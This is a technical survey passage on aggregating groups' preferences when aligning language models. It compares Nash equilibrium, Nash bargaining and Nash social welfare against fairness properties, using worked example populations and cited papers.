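Papers on language models mention bargaining more often than they compute the Nash bargaining solution for groups of people. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists the method of Zhong and colleagues as "Pessimistic Nash Bargaining", but their revised paper calls it "Pessimistic Nash Welfare" and has no disagreement point. *S2T-RLHF* uses the bargaining formula, but applies it to training signals rather than people.

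The closest use is a result in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) about models that train on their own output. The model repeatedly generates a pool of candidates, a selection step picks one, and the model trains on the selected outputs. Each selection follows one reward function with probability q and a second with probability 1 − q, where q can represent the relative size of two user groups.

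They prove that if the two rewards favour clearly different outputs, and every other output becomes less likely at each round, the model converges to a mixture that gives the first group's favourites a share q. They also show that, among mixtures of the two sets of favourites, this one maximizes the product of the groups' gains over their disagreement utilities, with exponents q and 1 − q. Each group's disagreement utility is what it would get if the model produced only the other group's favourites. On the 60/40 population the disagreement point is (0, 0), and with q = 0.6 the result is (0.6, 0.4), as in the table.

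The theorem compares only mixtures of the two groups' favourite responses, which can exclude a policy that is better for both groups. Suppose each group's favourite has a reward of 5 for that group and 0 for the other, and a compromise response has a reward of 3.5 for both. If all three responses start with equal probability, q = 0.6 and the pool of candidates is large, the update rule lowers the compromise's probability every round until the model almost never gives it. The groups end up with expected rewards of about 3 and 2, although always giving the compromise would provide 3.5 to each. The outcome is therefore a weighted bargaining solution among the mixtures, but it is not even Pareto efficient in expected utilities among all policies.

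Their experiments used artificial preferences. In the text experiment, they retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two target lengths. Its output lengths stayed more varied the further apart the targets were. An image experiment was less reassuring for minority preferences. When one of two preferred image classes guided 30% of the selections, the entropy of the classes in the output, a measure of variety, fell to 0.036. A 30/70 mixture would have an entropy of about 0.61, while 0.036 corresponds to more than 99% of the images belonging to one class.

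Two other papers from 2026 use the language of negotiation with simulated people. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by having two copies of it, with opposing personas, discuss a dilemma. The reward is zero if they fail to agree. If they agree, another model scores the result on a single scale, so there are no separate utilities to multiply.

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) come closer to a bargain between groups, though they steer a finished model instead of training one. For each country, they prompt the model to answer as three age groups and as the country as a whole, using personas written from survey data. They then score small adjustments by how much closer each one brings the answer to each persona's view, compared with the model's ordinary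 answer.

That ordinary answer works rather like a disagreement point. But the score adds up gains and losses, with extra weight on losses, so a large gain for some personas can outweigh a loss for another. Dao-Sy and colleagues therefore call the method "bargaining-inspired". In tests across 20 countries, it brought the answers of six of the seven models 10 to 24% closer to people's recorded moral preferences. Most of the improvement came from the panel of personas and pooling earlier decisions for the same country. The step that resembles bargaining contributed less.

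## Computing the Nash social welfare optimum

The bargaining solution depends on a disagreement point. Nash social welfare multiplies the raters' utilities directly, so nobody has to decide what would happen if the raters failed to agree. For n raters with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the rule picks the policy that maximizes

u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, or equivalently ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ.

The logarithmic form weighs percentage changes in utility, so doubling one rater's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as doubling another's from 0.4 to 0.8. Switching from the best policy to any other never produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

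With 100 raters from the 60/40 population, the Nash product has one factor per rater. Its logarithm is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of giving A, and it is largest at p = 0.6. Switching from there to always giving A would raise each majority rater's utility from 0.6 to 1, a gain of about 67%, and cut each minority rater's from 0.4 to 0, a loss of 100%. Summed over all raters, these percentage changes cancel exactly, so the switch isn't worth making.

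### The origin and the zero of utility

A product of utilities makes sense only if zero utility has a meaning for each person. Nakamura and Kaneko assign utility 0 to their origin, the state that is among the worst for everyone, so no state gives anyone negative utility.

In the 60/40 population, a useless answer could serve as the origin. If some raters thought A was worse than the useless answer, the developer would need a different origin, one that no rater prefers to any other response.

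The product is zero if any rater's utility is zero. If the model always gives A, for example, the minority's utility is zero, so the product is zero however much the majority gains. Maximizing the product therefore gives every rater positive utility whenever some policy can. Such a policy exists if each rater values at least one response above zero, because a lottery can include all of these responses.

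Without lotteries, there may be no policy that gives everyone positive utility. Always giving A and always giving B both have a product of zero. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) handles such cases by first finding the largest set of people who can all get positive utility, then maximizing the product for them alone. For the 60/40 population, this would mean always giving A. *TriAlign* (2026), a method for training personalized language models, adds a small positive constant to each social group's reward before taking logarithms. This keeps the objective finite when a group's reward is zero, but the objective then no longer rules out leaving a group at zero.

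### Between the sum and the minimum

Zhong and colleagues place the rule in a family of welfare functions that a single number, α, controls. Each function raises the utilities to the power α, averages them and takes the result to the power 1/α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0 it becomes the product (strictly, the product's nth root), and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the utility of whoever has least. With one term per rater, the 60/40 population gives these results:

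| α | What the rule maximizes | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average utility | 100% |
| 0.5 | | 69% |
| 0 | Product of utilities | 60% |
| −1 | | 55% |
| Minus infinity | Lowest utility | 50% |

Lower values of α put more weight on raters with lower utility. The probability of A matches the share of raters who want it only at α = 0. This pattern extends beyond the example. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) consider rules that apply an increasing, strictly concave function to each utility and maximize the sum. They report that the logarithm is the only such function that always gives a group of like-minded people at least its proportional share.

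### Counting raters or counting groups

The 60/40 lottery depends on giving each rater a factor in the Nash product. With one factor for each group instead, the best policy gives A and B half the time each, even in a population split 99 to 1. This is the same result as when two equal parties bargained from (0, 0).

Whether that is reasonable depends on what the groups are. Aziz and colleagues discuss a similar feature of the rule that maximizes the lowest utility, which treats any number of like-minded people as one person. They find this sensible for a club that must offer every member some important training, but not for dividing a public budget, where the number of people who share a preference should matter. They also prove that when each person has a factor in the product, taking part raises the probability of an outcome the person likes, unless that probability was already 1. When groups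 count equally, adding a rater who shares a group's tastes does not change the result.

A product over groups, with each group's factor weighted by its size, gives the same result as a product over individual raters only if everyone in a group has the same utilities. A group average of 0.5 could mean that every member gets 0.5, or that half get 1 and the rest get 0. The product over groups is the same in both cases, but the product over raters is zero in the second.

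### What the product guarantees to groups of raters

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin study people who simply like or dislike each outcome. The outcomes are shared, like the time slots of a club's meetings, and the rule chooses a lottery over them or a division of time between them. In the terms used here, a rater's utility is the probability that the policy gives a response the rater likes. They prove that maximizing the product, with one factor per person, satisfies two properties:

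- **Average Fair Share.** Take any group whose members all like some response in common. Their average utility is at least the group's share of the population.
- **Core Fair Share.** Let any group control a part of the probability equal to its share of the population. The group cannot spend that part on a policy of its own, get nothing from the rest, and leave every member at least as well off and someone better off.

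In one of their examples, the first of four people likes only A, the second likes A and B, the third likes only B and the fourth likes only C. A policy that gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30% satisfies Average Fair Share. For instance, the two people who like A have an average utility of 0.525, and the property requires 0.5. But the policy fails Core Fair Share, because the first three people control 75% of the probability and would all gain by splitting it evenly between A and B, with 37.5% on each. The policy that maximizes the product of utilities gives A 37.5%, B 37.5% and C 25%, and it satisfies both properties.

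Both proofs use the rule about percentage changes. Let u\* be the raters' utilities at the best policy and u their utilities at any other. The ratios u/u\* sum to at most n over all n raters. For Average Fair Share, let the other policy always give a response that all s raters in a group like. Each member's utility is then 1, so the group's values of 1/u\* sum to at most n and average at most n/s. The average of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, so the group's average u\* is at least s/n. For Core Fair Share, suppose a group could gain by spending its share of the probability on some policy. The ratio u/u\* for that policy would be at least n/s for every member and greater for at least one, so the group's ratios alone would sum to more than n, which contradicts the bound.

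In the 60/40 population, Average Fair Share requires at least 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, which only the 60/40 lottery provides. The 50/50 lottery fails because it gives the majority only 0.5. A developer who gives each group one factor in the Nash product therefore cannot cite this theorem.

Both properties cover every possible group, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. This is useful when nobody knows which traits divide the raters. However, Average Fair Share guarantees only a group's average. In the four-person example, the two people who like A average 0.56, but the first of them gets 0.375.

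The rule also needs data that pairwise comparisons do not supply. Someone who prefers A to B might like both responses or neither. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) points out that Core Fair Share still holds if raters have graded utilities instead of simple likes. But the developer then has to learn those utilities.

When each group likes only its own responses, maximizing the product also gives each group a share of the probability equal to its share of the raters, and divides that probability among the group's responses as if the other groups were absent. Suppose one rater likes only A, a second only B and a third only C. Each response gets one third. If the third rater switches to liking only B, A still gets one third, whereas maximizing the sum would give A nothing and maximizing the minimum would give it half.

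Proportional treatment reduces total utility somewhat. In the 60/40 population, the average utility is 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always giving A. Aziz and colleagues simulated random likes and dislikes for 3 to 20 people and 3 to 20 outcomes. The product rule achieved 88 to 98% of the highest possible total on average, depending on the numbers of people and outcomes, and just under 70% in the worst single case.

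### Raters can gain by misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The product rule is not strategyproof, because a rater can gain by hiding support for a popular response and letting others secure it.

A small case of a construction by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen shows how a rater can gain by misreporting. Of seven raters, three like only A, two like B and C, one likes A and B, and one likes A and C. If everyone is honest, the rule gives A about 65% of the time and B and C about 17% each, so the rater who likes A and B has a utility of 0.83. If that rater claims to like only B, the probabilities become 57% for A, 43% for B and 0% for C, and the rater's utility rises to 1 because they like every response the rule now gives.

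A strategyproof rule would remove the incentive to lie, but Aziz, Lederer and Vollen cite a theorem that no such rule can be Pareto efficient by expected utilities and also give everyone a positive utility. They show that under the product rule, lying can at most double a rater's utility, even when raters report graded utilities. No rule that satisfies Average Fair Share can guarantee a smaller factor. In almost every population they simulated, someone could gain by lying, but the gains were never large.

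Developers who care more about truthful answers from raters than about efficiency can use the conditional utilitarian rule. It gives each rater an equal share of the probability and assigns that share to whichever of the rater's liked responses has the most support from others. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting which responses they like, and it also gives the 60/40 lottery in the 60/40 population. In some other populations, it picks a policy that is worse for everyone than an available alternative.

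### The theorem about dividing private goods

The best-known fairness theorem for Nash social welfare concerns a different problem, dividing objects such as furniture among people when each object must go to one person. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the division with the largest product of utilities is Pareto efficient and "envy-free up to one good". This means that one person may prefer another's bundle, but would no longer prefer it if a certain single item were removed. Otherwise, moving a well-chosen item to the envious person would increase the product. With five equally valued items and three people, for example, two people get two items each and the third gets one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is larger than 3 × 1 × 1.

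The theorem does not apply to a response that everyone shares. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who eat at the same restaurant although only Alice likes the food. Bob would gain nothing by trading places with Alice, because he would still be eating the same meal. Similarly, raters of a single model may dislike its response, but no other rater has a better one.

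Conitzer and colleagues study groups that make several shared decisions without lotteries. They prove that under the product rule, each of n people could reach 1/n of the utility they would get by deciding everything themselves, if they could change one decision. A second guarantee is based on the utility a person is sure to get when people take turns settling one issue each and that person always goes last. The product rule guarantees more than half of that amount for private goods, but the proven guarantee for shared decisions is only 1/n of it, or a tenth with ten people. They show that this guarantee cannot be improved much.

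### Learning the utilities from comparisons

All of these results assume the utilities are known. Zhong and colleagues study how to maximize the product when a developer has only comparisons, each labeled with the party that made it.

Their method first estimates a reward function for each party. A reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, plus a constant that keeps every party's utility positive. The features could come from a pretrained language model. Each party has its own weights, but the method assumes all the weights are combinations of r shared patterns, where r is much smaller than d, so one party's comparisons can help estimate another's rewards.

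The second step is deliberately cautious. For each party, the method keeps every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the data. It scores each policy by the lowest product of the parties' utilities under these functions and picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose one response has an estimated utility of 0.8 for each of two parties, but the data are so sparse that the true utilities could be as low as 0.3. Another has an estimated utility of 0.6 for each, with enough data to put the true utilities at 0.5 or higher. The worst-case products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the method picks the second response.

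With M parties and n comparisons from each, the method's welfare (the Mth root of the product) falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

C × √[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per party roughly halves the bound. Sharing patterns between parties improves on separate estimation only when M is much larger than r², so the bound shows no saving for a population with two groups.

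Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for maximizing the average and for maximizing the minimum. The bound therefore measures how close the policy comes to the developer's chosen objective, and is no reason to think that the product is fairer. They also prove that the policy is approximately Pareto efficient in the parties' expected utilities, though the permitted error grows with the number of parties. Neither result guarantees any party a proportional share.

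The guarantees also hold only relative to deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a given prompt. In the earlier example of a compromise worth 0.4 to each of two raters, the method would pick the compromise even though the coin toss is better. Having many prompts partly makes up for this. If ten equally common prompts raise the same 60/40 conflict, a deterministic policy can give A on five of them and B on the other five, which is the best result when the two groups count equally.

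The proofs assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison, that the parties' tastes are stable and varied enough to reveal the common patterns, and that raters answer honestly. The last assumption is doubtful, since Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that methods like theirs are not strategyproof.

The main test used artificial data that fit the model, with 3 prompts, 9 responses and 24 parties in three clusters. At every sample size, the method came closer to the best product than separate estimation did. Methods that pooled all the comparisons fell substantially short of the best product however much data they had. This happened even when every party had equal total weight, so unequal sample sizes cannot explain the gap.

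*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which also learns features that groups have in common, offers some evidence from language tasks. It outperformed MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off group, in almost all experiments. The advantage came from better reward estimates for groups with little data, so this result supports the first step of Zhong and colleagues' method but does not test the product as an objective.

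## Testing whether a fairness result carries over

The three constructions give different answers for the 60/40 population. Each pair below lists a majority rater's utility first and a minority rater's second. The Nash equilibrium gives (1, 0), and maximizing the welfare product with one factor per rater gives (0.6, 0.4). Nash bargaining between two equal parties gives (0.5, 0.5) if both get zero utility from disagreement, and (0.8, 0.2) if disagreement keeps a reference policy that already gives those utilities. If a fairness property rules out one of these outcomes, the construction that produces that outcome does not have the property.

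To test a claim that applies a theorem about one construction to another, one can state the property exactly, including whom it protects and whether it concerns utilities or rankings, then compute all three outcomes for one small population and look for a violation. A single violation refutes the claim, because the theorem was supposed to hold for every population. If there is no violation, the property could still fail for another population, so the claim needs its own proof.

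The exact statement of a fairness result matters because the usual descriptions are imprecise. *S2T-RLHF*, for example, introduces Nash bargaining as a fair and Pareto efficient way to divide joint gains. "Fair" could mean any of several properties tested below, and "Pareto efficient" has two meanings, of which the equilibrium satisfies only one.

Unless stated otherwise, the tests below assume that policies have no KL penalty, raters always choose the response they value more, and the welfare product has one factor per rater.

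### Majority support

A policy has majority support if it wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. The equilibrium has this property by definition. To test the other two constructions, add a compromise response, C, to the 60/40 population:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is still the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium still gives (1, 0).

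C maximizes the welfare product. Switching from C to A would raise each majority rater's utility by 43% (from 0.7 to 1) and cut each minority rater's by 100%. Weighted by group size, the gain is 0.6 × 43% = 26% and the loss is 40%. Switching to B would give a weighted gain of 0.4 × 43% = 17% and a weighted loss of 60%. The change from switching to any lottery is an average of these changes, so no lottery does better than C either.

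Bargaining from (0, 0) also leads to C. The product of the two parties' gains is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 at C, while the best lottery between A and B reaches 0.25. Moving from C to either A or B would raise one party's gain by 43% and reduce the other's by 100%, which is a net proportional loss when the parties have equal weights.

C loses to A by 60 to 40, so neither the welfare product nor bargaining guarantees majority support. Changing the disagreement point does not provide that guarantee either. Suppose the disagreement point is a reference policy that gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the new policy gives C with probability s and A otherwise, the majority's utility is 1 − 0.3s and the minority's is 0.7s. The product of gains is (0.2 − 0.3s)(0.7s − 0.2), which is largest at s = 0.48. Both groups gain, with utilities of 0.86 for the majority and 0.33 for the minority, but always giving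 A would beat this policy in 55% of comparisons.

The three constructions respond differently to the value of the compromise, C. If C is worth c to everyone, the welfare product always gives C when 0.6 × (1 − c)/c is at most 0.4, which happens when c is at least 0.6. For bargaining from (0, 0), the threshold is 0.5. The equilibrium has no threshold, because 60% of raters prefer A to C whether C is worth 0.01 or 0.99. Even when C is worth 0.99, the equilibrium gives (1, 0) although (0.99, 0.99) is available. Someone who believes that majorities should decide may accept that result, but should not then defend it with fairness theorems about the welfare product.

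### Efficiency

If some policy gives everyone a positive utility, the welfare optimum is Pareto efficient in expected utilities, because a change that helped someone and hurt no one would increase the product. The same argument, applied to gains over the disagreement point, shows that the bargaining solution is efficient if some policy lets every party gain.

The argument uses a product of utilities, which the preference game does not have. To see whether the equilibrium is efficient anyway, take three groups of equal size and four responses:

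| | Worth 1 | Worth 0.8 | Worth 0.7 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | D | B |

A, B and C form the three-way cycle described earlier, and each also beats D by two to one. The equilibrium produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D. Against a rival that always produces A, this mixture wins half the time when it produces A, a third of the time when it produces B and two thirds of the time when it produces C, which averages one half. It also averages one half against B and against C, and it beats D two thirds of the time.

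Under the equilibrium, each group gets its best, second-best and worst responses equally often, so everyone's expected utility is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6. Always giving D would give everyone 0.7. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient in expected utility, and every rater would prefer always getting D, even though D loses two thirds of its comparisons.

D has the highest welfare product. Moving from D to A would change the groups' utilities by +43%, −100% and +14%, a net loss. By symmetry, moving to B or C would also be a net loss. If the groups bargain as equal parties from zero utility, the result is also D, for the same reason.

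Even so, the equilibrium is efficient when judged by rankings. Brandl and colleagues report that it meets three such standards, which differ in how they use a rater's ranking of responses to compare two lotteries:

- Ex post efficiency requires only that every response the policy can give is Pareto efficient by rankings. A, B and C are each some group's favourite, so the mixture passes.
- SD-efficiency uses stochastic dominance. As *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) explains, one lottery dominates another for a rater if it gives at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. D does not dominate the mixture in this sense. If the third-place response were worth 0.1 instead of 0.7, the rankings would be the same, but D would give everyone 0.1 while the mixture still gave 0.6.
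- PC-efficiency uses pairwise comparison. A rater prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the response they rank higher. Every group prefers the mixture to D, because two times in three it produces something they like more.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) notes that PC-efficiency implies SD-efficiency, which in turn implies ex post efficiency. The equilibrium is PC-efficient. If another policy were at least as good for every rater in the pairwise sense and better for some, it would win more than half its comparisons with the equilibrium, averaged over raters, which no policy can do.

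Rankings alone cannot show that D is better than the mixture. With first, second and last place worth 1, 0.8 and 0, everyone prefers D to the mixture only if third place is worth more than 0.6. A paper can therefore correctly call the equilibrium Pareto efficient based on the rankings, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that nobody could gain without someone losing.

A KL penalty can break even ex post efficiency. The penalized equilibrium reweights the reference policy, so every response the reference can produce keeps some probability. Suppose all raters prefer A to a useless response, and the reference produces each half the time. The odds of A at equilibrium are exp(0.5/τ), so the useless response still appears 0.7% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 38% of the time at τ = 1.

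### Proportional share

Maximising the welfare product guarantees like-minded raters a utility at least equal to their share of the population if their favourite response is worth 1 to them. The equilibrium doesn't guarantee this, since it gives the minority 0 when their share is 0.4. Bargaining doesn't guarantee it either. It gives the majority, whose share is 0.6, only 0.5 when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and it gives the minority only 0.2 when the disagreement point is (0.8, 0.2).

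Another definition of proportionality uses probabilities instead of utilities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group raters by the response they rank first. They call a method population-proportional if the probability of each group's favourite, divided by the group's share of raters, is at least some positive number α. Because α may differ between populations, the weakest form of the definition requires only that every group's favourite has a positive probability. They prove that neither the equilibrium nor standard RLHF without a KL penalty meets even this version. The 60/40 population is a counterexample for both methods, since each gives B with probability 0.

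The welfare product passes the utility test but fails this one. In the compromise population it always gives C, so the minority's favourite never appears. Each minority rater still has a utility of 0.7, above the 0.4 that a proportional share requires. Kim and colleagues point out that their definition uses only raters' first choices.

No method could satisfy their definition in this population and also be efficient by expected utilities. If a policy sometimes gives A and sometimes gives B, moving one percentage point of probability from each of them to C would make everyone better off, because each group would lose 0.01 from its favourite and gain 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 from the compromise. Kim and colleagues propose an algorithm that is both population-proportional and Pareto efficient, which is possible because they judge efficiency by rankings.

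The product's own guarantee also depends on knowing utilities. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters, who rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Its fairness standard is the core, which extends Core Fair Share to graded utilities. If every voter likes only their first choice, the only lottery in the core gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. If the second voter is instead indifferent among all three options, everyone could agree to A all the time, which would help the other two and leave the second voter no worse off. The first lottery is then no longer in the core, even though the rankings are the same, so no rule that uses only rankings can always find a lottery in the core.

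### The disagreement floor

Bargaining guarantees that no party ends up below its disagreement utility. Suppose disagreement means keeping the reference policy, which gives each majority rater 0.8 and each minority rater 0.2 in the original 60/40 population. The welfare optimum of (0.6, 0.4) leaves each majority rater 0.2 below their disagreement utility, and the equilibrium leaves each minority rater 0.2 below theirs, so neither meets the guarantee.

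In this case the floor also conflicts with proportional share, because keeping both groups at or above their reference utilities requires giving A exactly 80% of the time, while proportional share requires exactly 60%. So no method can guarantee both for every reference policy.

An experiment with human ratings suggests that the equilibrium can leave some groups worse off than the reference policy in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person and computed the equilibrium among policies close to a reference that served each coffee equally often. They tested it on people whose comparisons they had left out of training. Compared with the reference, the equilibrium raised average utility for the population as a whole but lowered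 it for several subgroups. The subgroups overlapped and were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. If each subgroup were a party to a bargain and the reference were the disagreement point, the equilibrium would leave some parties worse off than no agreement.

### Average utility

The distortion theorem of Gölz and colleagues guarantees that the equilibrium achieves a certain fraction of the best possible average utility. In the 60/40 population, always giving A achieves the best possible average, 0.6, but its welfare product is zero. A policy can therefore have the best possible distortion and the worst possible Nash social welfare, so a bound on distortion guarantees nothing about the welfare product.

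Ebadian and colleagues avoid the confusion by defining a separate distortion for Nash welfare, which they measure as the geometric mean of the raters' utilities (the nth root of their product, for n raters). This distortion is the best achievable Nash welfare divided by the Nash welfare a rule delivers. They also use a measure called proportional fairness. For each alternative policy, they divide each rater's utility under the alternative by their utility under the current policy, then average these ratios over all raters. Proportional fairness is the highest such average. Its minimum is 1, which it reaches at the Nash welfare optimum, and it is infinite if the current policy gives zero utility to a rater who could have had more.

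Applied to the 60/40 population, the three measures give:

| Policy | Probability of A | Best average utility ÷ actual | Best Nash welfare ÷ actual | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Bargaining from (0.8, 0.2) | 80% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 and an even reference | 73% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Welfare product | 60% | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
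| Bargaining from (0, 0) | 50% | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

For example, for the policy that gives A 80% of the time, the worst alternative is always giving B. That would multiply each minority rater's utility by five and reduce each majority rater's to zero, so the average ratio would be 0.4 × 5 = 2.

Ebadian and colleagues prove that a policy's proportional fairness is never smaller than its Nash-welfare ratio, so any upper bound on proportional fairness also bounds the Nash-welfare ratio. For voters who submit full rankings of m options, they show that some rule keeps both within a constant times log m, whatever the voters' utilities, and that no rule can do better in general. Their proof applies von Neumann's minimax theorem to proportional fairness. The same theorem applies to the preference game, where the payoffs are win rates, but the equilibrium of that game has no such guarantee, as the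 first row of the table shows.

The guarantee on average utility doesn't carry over to the welfare product either. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, the equilibrium achieves at least 39% of the best average utility. Consider 100 raters, of whom ten like only A and each of the other 90 likes only a response that nobody else likes. Maximizing the welfare product gives A 10% of the time and each of the other responses 1% of the time. The average utility is then (10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01)/100 = 0.019, which is 19% of the best average, the 0.1 achieved by always giving A. Bargaining with one party per rater and a disagreement utility of zero for everyone gives the same result.

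A group can also do badly even when the average is good. Brodkey and colleagues observe that the equilibrium's guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to subgroups. Often no single shared policy can provide such a guarantee for every subgroup. If three groups each like only their own response, any policy gives at least one group a utility of 1/3 or less, which is below 39% of the utility of 1 that the group could get from its own policy.

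They let the model respond differently to different users. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group on a list chosen in advance, and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted mixture of those groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights for all the groups the rater belongs to. With enough data, the average utility in every listed group meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues, measured against the best single policy for that group. This result required a new algorithm and a new proof, but it uses the same inequality linking win rates to utilities.

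In the coffee experiment, the best average utility the worst-off group could have had was 1.28 times what it got from the equilibrium, 1.12 times what it got from the untrained reference, and 1.08 times what it got from the group-based method. These ratios come from simulated raters who always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisier choices (β = 4), the ratio was 1.27 for the equilibrium and 1.09 for the group-based method.

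In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The ratios were 1.36 for the equilibrium and 1.07 for the group-based method. This time the reference did worst, at 1.74, partly because a third of the time it gave one of two factually wrong answers. If a method guarantees a group only what the reference policy gives it, the guarantee offers little protection to a group that the reference serves poorly.

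### The zero of utility

The next property is that adding a constant to one group's utilities doesn't change the chosen policy. Gölz and colleagues note that even unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons can't identify this constant.

In the 60/40 population, add 1 to the minority's utilities, so that A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 2. With 100 raters, the logarithm of the welfare product becomes

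60 ln p + 40 ln(2 − p).

The slope of the product's logarithm is 60/p − 40/(2 − p), which is positive for every p up to 1, so the best policy now gives A 100% of the time instead of 60%, even though nobody's preferences or choices have changed. The minority now appears to have a utility of 1 even when it never gets its way, so the product no longer falls to zero in that case.

Adding a constant c to the minority's utilities raises the probability of A to 0.6 × (1 + c), until it reaches 100% at c = 2/3. Adding 1 to the majority's utilities instead lowers the probability of A to 20%.

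Adding the same constant to everyone's utility does not solve the problem. If both groups' utilities rise by c, the best probability of A is 0.6 + 0.2c, which is 80% at c = 1 and 100% at c = 2. When all utilities are large, a gain of 0.1 is nearly the same percentage for everyone, so maximizing the product becomes much like maximizing the average. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees are conditional on the constant they add to every party's reward. A developer who chose a very large constant to be safe would be moving from Nash welfare towards average utility.

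The bargaining outcome stays the same if the disagreement point shifts too. The minority's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 1, so its gain is still (2 − p) − 1 = 1 − p, and two equal parties still settle on p = 0.5. If the developer forgot to update the disagreement point, the Nash product would be p(2 − p) and the policy would always give A. The equilibrium doesn't change because the minority still prefers B to A and the win rate is still 60%.

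Another test is whether the result stays the same when one group's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. Ebadian and colleagues point out that Nash welfare passes, because the multiplication changes every policy's product by the same factor. Nash bargaining passes if the group's disagreement utility is multiplied by the same number. The Nash equilibrium passes if raters always choose what they value more, but it can fail if their choices are noisy. In the earlier example with β = 5, reducing the majority's utility for A from 1 to 0.1 made the majority's choices so unreliable that the equilibrium switched from A to B. Maximizing Nash welfare would have selected A 60% of the time in both cases.

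### Exact duplicates: a property all three share

Suppose the model can also produce A′, a duplicate of A that every rater values and compares just as they do A. In the 60/40 population, adding A′ changes neither anyone's utility nor the total probability of producing A or A′ under any of the three constructions. This is also true in general, but the reasons differ between constructions.

In the proof for the equilibrium, the duplicate A′ has the same win rate as A against every other response and ties with A itself, so moving probability between the two doesn't change how any two policies compare. A policy is therefore an equilibrium of the larger game exactly when merging A and A′ gives an equilibrium of the original game. Brandl and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers variants that raters can tell apart, provided that no rater ranks any other response between them.

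The proof for the welfare product is that adding A′ makes no new combination of utilities available, so the highest product stays the same. Aziz and colleagues make this point about any rule that depends only on the utilities a policy provides. Moving probability between two outcomes that the same people like makes no difference under such a rule.

The bargaining solution also depends only on the available utilities and the disagreement point, so its proof further requires that the duplicate not change the disagreement point. Suppose disagreement means picking a candidate response at random. The disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5) when the candidates are A and B, and (2/3, 1/3) when they are A, A′ and B. In both cases neither party can gain without the other losing, so the solution is the disagreement point, and adding the duplicate changes it. The penalized equilibrium has the same weakness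 if its reference policy picks a candidate at random. At τ = 0.1, the duplicate raises the combined probability of A and A′ from 73% to 84%.

The equilibrium and the welfare product share this property only for exact duplicates. Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicates can change the equilibrium, however close the match. Suppose that of 10,001 raters, 5,000 like only A, 5,000 like only B, and one values A at 0.499 and B at 0.500. B wins by one vote, so the equilibrium always gives B. Now add a near-duplicate of A that the last rater values at 0.501 and everyone else values exactly as they value A. It beats B by one vote and also beats A (if indifferent raters split evenly), so the equilibrium always gives the near-duplicate. Utility goes from 0 to 1 for the 5,000 raters who like A and from 1 to 0 for the 5,000 who like B. Maximizing the welfare product gives each side about half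 the probability both before and after the near-duplicate is added.

### Properties and constructions compared

Each "no" in the table below is based on an example population worked out above, and each "yes" is based on a proof for that construction. The entries assume that there is no KL penalty, that some policy gives every rater positive utility, and that every bargaining party can gain.

| Property | Equilibrium | Bargaining solution | Welfare product, one factor per rater |
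|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at least half its comparisons against any policy | Yes | No: chooses C over A | No: chooses C over A |
| Efficient by rankings (ex post) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient by expected utilities | No: gives everyone 0.6 when D gives 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Like-minded raters get a utility at least equal to their share | No: the minority gets 0 | No: the majority gets 0.5 | Yes, if their favourite is worth 1 |
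| Every group's favourite has a positive probability | No: never gives B | No: always gives C | No: always gives C |
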